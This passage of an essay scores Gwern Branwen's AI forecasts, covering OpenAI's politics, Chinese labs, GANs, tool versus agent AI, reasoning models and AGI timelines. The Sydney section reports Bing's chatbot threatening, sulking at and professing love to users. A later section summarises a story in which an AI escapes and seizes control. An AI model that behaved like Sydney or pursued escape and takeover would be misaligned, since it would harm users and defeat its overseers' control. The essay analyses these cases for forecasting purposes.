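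Gwern was early in predicting that leading researchers would start switching to neural networks for data in tables, such as customer records. The standard method was to combine many decision trees. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a pretrained network that beat carefully tuned trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. This result came after his deadline and covered only small tables, so his own verdict, "largely true", is somewhat generous.

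Gwern guessed that a surprise might come from mathematics. He thought automated theorem proving might be near a "phase transition", because language models could now write code and reason in steps, and could be combined with programs that search for proofs. In January 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. Two months after Gwern's deadline, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, a silver-medal score. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points.

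In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Few people expected progress this fast. Forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 expected AI to score about 13% on a set of school competition problems by mid-2022, but a Google model scored 50% a month after Gwern's post. Early in 2022, two AI safety researchers estimated the chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano put it at 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Gwern's instinct was better than these forecasts, but he wrote only "Perhaps math?", which can't be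 compared with a probability. His forecast counts as *partly right* because the clearest jump came just after the deadline.

### OpenAI and its people

Gwern thinks OpenAI got ahead because it had taste. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, written in June 2024, he pointed out that in 2020 OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind or Google Brain, but it had a handful of people who bet heavily on scaling just as scaling started to work. He argued that knowing about scaling was not enough, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published the first modern paper on scaling laws and Baidu had done little with it. He gave this explanation after the fact, and people tend to credit winners with good taste. Still, it fits well with Google's refusal to release the chatbot it had in December 2022.

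He wrote that essay to warn that OpenAI might have lost this quality. Most of the people he credited had left. Anyone with money could now follow the path they had found, so OpenAI could look healthy for years and then miss the next big idea. He thought OpenAI was either fine or already bound to fail without knowing it, with few possibilities in between.

Gwern's warning about OpenAI seems to have been *partly right*. Three months after the warning, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models that every other lab then copied, so it had not missed the next big idea. But it no longer leads. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked its best model behind one from Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded and which Gwern had named as a place where the visionaries were going.

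He did better on OpenAI's internal politics, and there he gave numbers. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and a law firm was investigating. In March 2024, in *An OA update*, Gwern read a leak to the *New York Times* as the last move of a losing side and concluded that Altman had won. He made these forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
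|---|---|---|
| Altman still chief executive on 1 June | 85% | Yes |
| Altman back on the board | 60% | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, gone or diminished by the end of the year | 90% | Yes |
| Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gone or diminished by the end of the year | 75% | Yes |
| The full report stays unpublished | 85% | Yes |
| Microsoft's observer on the board gets a vote | 25% | No |

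A Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gwern scores 0.06 on this list. That excludes his 75% forecast that Altman's plan for chip factories would continue as a serious effort, which had no deadline. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had shelved the factories, and counting the forecast as a miss raises his score to 0.13. That is still good, but less impressive than it looks, because Altman returned to the board almost at once and most of the answers depended on the single judgment that he had won.

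Gwern backed that judgment with money by betting that Murati would not last through 2025. He and an unnamed AI researcher each put up $1,000. At his own estimate of 75%, his expected profit was $500, and in fact somewhat more because the bet ran a year longer than his forecast. She resigned on 25 September 2024. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s slow-motion train wreck*, treated her departure as one more episode in a long drama, but in March it had not seemed inevitable to the researcher who bet against Gwern. Gwern noticed that it had also surprised many people at OpenAI, and wondered whether he should have taken more bets. The forecast was right, and it is one of the few in his AI record that someone bet money against.

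### China

In May 2022 Gwern thought that the output of Chinese models was underwhelming and that Xi Jinping was wrecking the country's technology industry. Figures published two years later supported him. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) lists 61 notable American machine-learning models in 2023 and 15 Chinese ones. He had also worried that Chinese research was becoming secret, but Chinese labs instead became the main source of strong models that anyone can download.

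He expanded the argument in November 2024 in *The State of Chinese AI*, calling it an extreme case made for the sake of argument and admitting that he knows no Mandarin. He wrote that American export controls had left China with perhaps hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, in small, scattered lots that were useless for training a leading model. In his view, Chinese companies had neither the will nor the incentive to take risks, so they would copy each Western advance and always be "just 6 months behind". He suggested three questions that readers could use to judge whether he was right.

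*After six months, where did the research result that everyone is rushing to imitate come from?* It came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company in Hangzhou, which published its reasoning model R1 and the method behind it in January 2025. Laboratories around the world then set about reproducing it. OpenAI had already shown that such models were possible but had not published its method.

*After twelve months, is the best AI data centre in China?* No, the largest were American.

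After eighteen months, Chinese models were not the best choice for the hardest tasks. The strongest models in May 2026 were American, and they still were in December, with the best Chinese ones some months behind.

So he was right about the gap but wrong about what the Chinese labs could do within it. DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 was built on, a month after his essay. It trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips of a type weakened for export, the kind of modest cluster he had dismissed. Going by the prices in Willison (2024), DeepSeek charged about a tenth as much for V3 as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

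V3 also counts against another of the 2022 forecasts. Gwern had suspected that much Chinese research on mixtures of experts was worthless, and later added that much of it was. He also doubted that a router should choose which experts handle each chunk of text, and later wrote that he had been right, since the field moved to "soft" designs with many small experts. But the example of the newer style linked on his page is DeepSeek's, and in V3 a router still picks 8 experts out of 256. V3 is a Chinese model that improves on the approach he doubted.

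Branwen has been more accurate than those who expected China to overtake the United States at any moment. But calling Chinese AI "overrated" is a judgment about other people's opinions, and by 2025 many people underrated it.

### Were GANs abandoned too early?

Gwern also made a claim in 2022 about the recent history of image generation, which later work has tested. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other, one making images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can turn pure noise into a new image step by step. GANs led the field until about 2020, when diffusion models began to replace them, a change that took a couple of years. The usual explanation was that GANs were unstable because training collapses when one network gets too far ahead of the other.

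Gwern argues in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* that this explanation is false at large scale. His main evidence is BigGAN, which Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind built in 2018. Its training tended to collapse eventually on ImageNet, a dataset of about a million images. Brock's team then trained it on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 300 million images, without retuning it, and it stayed stable. Gwern reasons that if GANs were inherently unstable, a dataset 300 times larger and far more varied should have made training collapse almost at once.

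He had also seen this himself in 2020, when he and some collaborators trained two kinds of GAN on about 110 million images, combined from every collection they had, and neither collapsed. He asked other researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed and received none. Brock told Branwen that he had simply moved on to other interests.

This is good evidence that large GANs can train stably, but little evidence about whether they would have made better pictures. Gwern reports that one of his two networks produced "suggestive blobs" and that a bug held back the other. He complains, correctly, that nobody had measured how GANs improve with compute, but this leaves his own view without evidence too. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, gives a reason for their decline other than fashion. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, he recalls colleagues objecting that training one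 network was hard enough without training a second inside the loop, and says that methods without this complication eventually won.

In 2023 Minguk Kang and colleagues ran something close to the missing experiment. They trained GigaGAN, a GAN with a billion parameters, on more than two billion captioned images. It made a picture in 0.13 seconds, while diffusion models took several seconds. It scored slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a standard measure of image quality, though worse than Google's best diffusion model. GANs did scale, but the team had to redesign an existing GAN first because simply enlarging it had made it unstable. This is roughly what Gwern's opponents would have predicted.

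He was *partly right*. Researchers had dropped GANs on weaker evidence than they thought, but nobody has shown that GANs would have beaten diffusion models if work on them had continued. Their main advantage, speed, shrank in late 2023, when developers began using a GAN's second network, the discriminator, to train diffusion models that need only one to four steps.

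## Did he foresee AI agents, reasoning models and the arrival date of AGI?

Several years before he wrote much about language models, Gwern was arguing that AI would end up acting on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested the opposite in 2012. Karnofsky's model for a safe AGI was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He pointed out that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best, but a tool then reports the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. In nearly all software the programmer can choose between the two, so Karnofsky thought the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

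Gwern's reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, dates from 2016, but he kept adding to it, and it now cites papers from 2022. He argues that people will abandon tools for agents because agents get more done and learn better.

### The person in the loop

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, and the software becomes s times faster, then

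speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay (h = 0.5). Even infinitely fast software can then only double the speed. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the software improves. If a decision takes ten minutes, five for the software and five for the person, removing the person makes it twice as fast. Once the software is ten times faster, the decision takes five and a half minutes, still including five for the person, and removing the person makes it eleven times as fast.

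People working with a program can also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes a slip of the mouse. He accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters might delay agents, but he expected the pressure towards them to continue. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that collections of narrow tools would outcompete agents economically.

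In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong tried to settle the matter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*. One user credited Karnofsky with anticipating chatbots that answer and then wait, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were already trying to turn those chatbots into agents. The companies succeeded in 2025, when programs that edit files, run code and correct their own mistakes became ordinary products.

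METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Nobody would approve each step of a job that long. People still have to check the result, since the model fails half the time, but they now do so at the end of the job instead of throughout it, so Gwern was right about the economics.

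### Do agents learn better?

His bolder claim was that agents also learn better than tools, because they can choose what to look at next instead of relying on whatever data people give them. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where "no" turns into "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. With examples picked at random, it needs around a thousand. If it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining stretch each time, it needs ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern saw the same advantage at every level of a neural network, from choosing which part of an input to focus on to choosing how long to compute. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

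He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. This is true but doesn't settle much, because it compares the best possible systems and doesn't show which kind is easier to build.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made roughly this objection in 2023. He agreed that agents would be useful and that people would build them, but thought that most of their intelligence would come from predicting static data. He compared a pretrained model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. He estimated that developers used 99.9% of the compute on the pretrained model and the rest on a light adapter that made it into a chatbot.

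The order of events supports Barak. The big reinforcement learning projects stalled outside games. Meanwhile, GPT-3, which did not choose its training data, could write essays and code in 2020, about five years before language models became dependable agents. A reader of the 2016 essay would have expected agency and intelligence to grow together, or agency to come first.

Gwern does not accept that there was a gap. In another LessWrong exchange he replied that language models show "an enormous amount of agency", because they learn from text written by people, who are agents, so imitating that text is a way of learning to act. He recalled that somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release. This explains well why chatbots turned into agents so easily, but it defends a different claim from the one in the essay. Gwern had said there that agents would be smarter because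 they choose their own data, and GPT-3 became smart without choosing any.

But Barak's numbers are now out of date. By DeepSeek's own figures, turning V3 into R1 took about 5% of the total computing time, some 50 times the share Barak had allowed for. Other developers have since used far more. Gwern's essay also lists dozens of papers on using AI to design neural networks, and he expected such networks to beat those designed by hand. That research produced little that lasted, and the standard design is still the transformer, which people at Google invented in 2017. Agents now write much of the code at AI companies, so he may yet be right about this, though through a different method. For now, his claim about learning is *partly right*.

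### A takeover story

In 2022 Gwern published "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a short story in which a company's training run produces an AI that escapes and seizes control too quickly for anyone to respond. He attached no probability to the story, but some of its assumptions can be checked.

The story assumes that a model nobody designed to be hostile could read about a hostile AI and start acting like one. Something like this happened, on a small scale, within a year. It also assumes that AI agents can do long pieces of technical work without help, which METR's figures support. The takeover is fast because the story assumes, third, that one system can leap far ahead of all others before people notice. Progress so far has been incremental, with several companies close together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as getting a bit more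 useful every month despite swings in mood, though its early-2026 update reports that many experts had begun to expect an intelligence explosion soon. As a forecast of a sudden takeoff, the story remains *undecided*.

### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and in long conversations it threatened users, sulked, or declared its love for them. ChatGPT had not behaved this way, and Gwern tried to explain the difference in the LessWrong thread *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*.

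OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network learns which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly. Gwern guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that had skipped this stage. He thought Microsoft was in a hurry and had only fine-tuned the model to imitate sample conversations.

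A model trained that way continues a conversation as such conversations usually go. It is polite to a polite user, but if the user starts a fight, the most likely continuation is more fighting, and each hostile reply makes the next one more likely. RLHF trains a model to return to being helpful, but imitation doesn't. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, described the same drift at the time, and Microsoft's first remedy was to limit the length of conversations.

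Gwern was right that Sydney was GPT-4, although he briefly doubted it. After an anonymous source told him it was not, he suggested that it might be a version of GPT-3 with much more training. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft said that the new Bing had been running an early version of it for five weeks, as GeekWire reported in *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*.

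He then wrote that the whole theory had been confirmed, which went too far. Microsoft had confirmed the model, but not that the original Sydney had been trained without RLHF. On 1 March Parakhin had mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" when describing Bing's new chat modes. Gwern read this as a sign that RLHF was a recent addition, but Parakhin did not say so. The best later evidence is a *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in the thread, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more before releasing it. Gwern took that to mean RLHF, and he may well be right, but the report doesn't specify the kind of training.

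Other evidence complicates his account. Fortune (2023) found a complaint dated 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, from a user in India whom Sydney had told "you are irrelevant and doomed". That was a week before ChatGPT came out, so the rush to compete with it can't have caused that outburst. Parakhin told the podcast Latent Space in April 2026 that the first Sydney had run on an older model built by Microsoft and Nvidia, and that his team had worked hard to make its personality polite but slightly edgy because that drew people in. Gwern had suspected that some of Sydney's character came from Microsoft's earlier chatbots, but he had put most of the blame on a missing stage of training. The cause of Sydney's misbehaviour is still unsettled, though a deliberately edgy character and a model prone to drift could easily have combined to produce what users saw.

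Gwern also predicted that Sydney would outlive the product, because news stories and screenshots about it would end up in the training data of later models, which could then play the character. About a year and a half later, he listed reports of Sydney-like behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. In the interview with Patel, he added that several chatbots had become unfriendly towards Kevin Roose, the journalist whose conversation with Sydney made it famous. Later models were certainly trained on text about Sydney. But the reports are anecdotes, and he had said that the behaviour must have been fairly likely in the first place for Sydney to show it, so similar models might have behaved that way without such text. This prediction is also *undecided*.

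### What o1 was for

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. Both reason at length before they answer, and they do better when given more time to compute, an effect called inference-time scaling. In a LessWrong comment that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 January, Gwern argued that such a model is most valuable as a source of training data for the next one, a point he thought most discussion of these models missed.

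The process he described works like this:

1. The model attempts a hard problem many times, reasoning at length.
2. Something checks the answers and keeps the attempts that succeeded. If one in a thousand does, a thousand attempts still yield a usable example.
3. Developers cut the dead ends from the successful attempts.
4. They train a new model on the cleaned-up reasoning, so that it reaches such answers more directly.
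5. The new model attempts harder problems, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, had improved in much the same way. It searched for good moves, trained its network to pick those moves without searching, and then searched again with the better network. Gwern pointed out that search alone soon stops helping, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If search were enough, computers would have mastered chess in the 1960s. To keep improving, the program has to train its network on what the search finds.

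DeepSeek confirmed the mechanism within days, when it published its method for R1. It trained a model by reinforcement learning, used that model to generate solutions, and discarded the wrong and garbled ones. It then trained a fresh copy of the base model on about 600,000 of the remaining solutions and 200,000 other examples. The same data also improved much smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition after training on the data, but only 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. OpenAI has never said whether it trained o3 on o1's solutions in this way, so Gwern's specific guess about those two models remains unconfirmed.

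Other people in the discussion asked where the feedback would come from. A computer can check a number or run a program, but it can't easily tell whether an essay or a business plan is good. Gwern himself warned that until the skills clearly carried over to distant subjects, the method might be a trick that raised scores once. The question about feedback turned out to be the best objection. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that the most surprising progress was in software engineering tasks that are easy to check. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and finds that models still struggle with such messy work.

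Gwern was less accurate about what companies would do with these models. He thought they had good reason to keep the strongest ones private and sell small, cheap copies. He said that Anthropic had already done so, using an unreleased Opus model to train a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later that January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no larger model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI released o3 to paying customers in April 2025. Overall, Gwern was *partly right* about reasoning models, and he got the important part right.

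### When would AGI arrive?

Gwern's only sequence of dates for AGI comes from the 2024 interview.

| Period | When he expected AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2005 to 2010 | Well past 2050 | Memory |
| From 2012, after AlexNet | About two years sooner with every year that passed | Memory |
| After AlphaGo | He suspected he had moved too far; no date | Memory |
| August 2024 | 2028, as a date for planning | Said at the time |

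The figures roughly fit together. Moving two years closer every year from 2012 to 2024 brings the date forward by 24 years, so he would have had to start at 2052 to reach 2028, and 2052 is hardly "well past" 2050. The rule could not have lasted much longer. Under it, the wait shrinks by three years every year, two because the date moves closer and one because time passes. Starting from 2028 in August 2024, the wait would have reached zero in the autumn of 2025.

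Branwen called 2028 "the Anthropic timeline" and a good starting point for personal planning, but he did not calculate the date himself. He reasoned that if AGI was three years away, it made sense to sketch a project and let a machine finish it, and if AGI came late, he could always go back and do the work. That argument would be sound even if he thought 2028 rather unlikely.

Anthropic published an earlier official date the following March. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as expecting systems in late 2026 or early 2027 that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic's models have arguably reached that level in mathematics, but not yet in most fields.

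Shane Legg has the best record here. As Branwen remembers it, Legg's blog predicted the first general systems around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Legg's own posts support the outline. At the end of 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and useful agents in 2025. Branwen was reading Legg's blog while he still put AGI past 2050, and he took more than a decade to reach the date Legg had already given. He still reached it well before most of the field. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers again in late 2023, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was still 2047.

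Forecasts made in 2026 treat 2028 as an early but plausible date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. That milestone is narrower than AGI and would probably come first. The Redwood author who was surprised by progress in software put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, twice the earlier estimate. Such forecasts have lately tended to be too cautious. For example, a January prediction of how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year already looked too low by early March (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

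Gwern does not seem to have given a newer date. In January 2025, after describing OpenAI staff's excitement about o3, he added that he did not think the company had achieved AGI or was about to. The verdict on his planning date is *undecided*. If AGI arrives in 2028, much of the credit for the date will belong to Anthropic and Legg.
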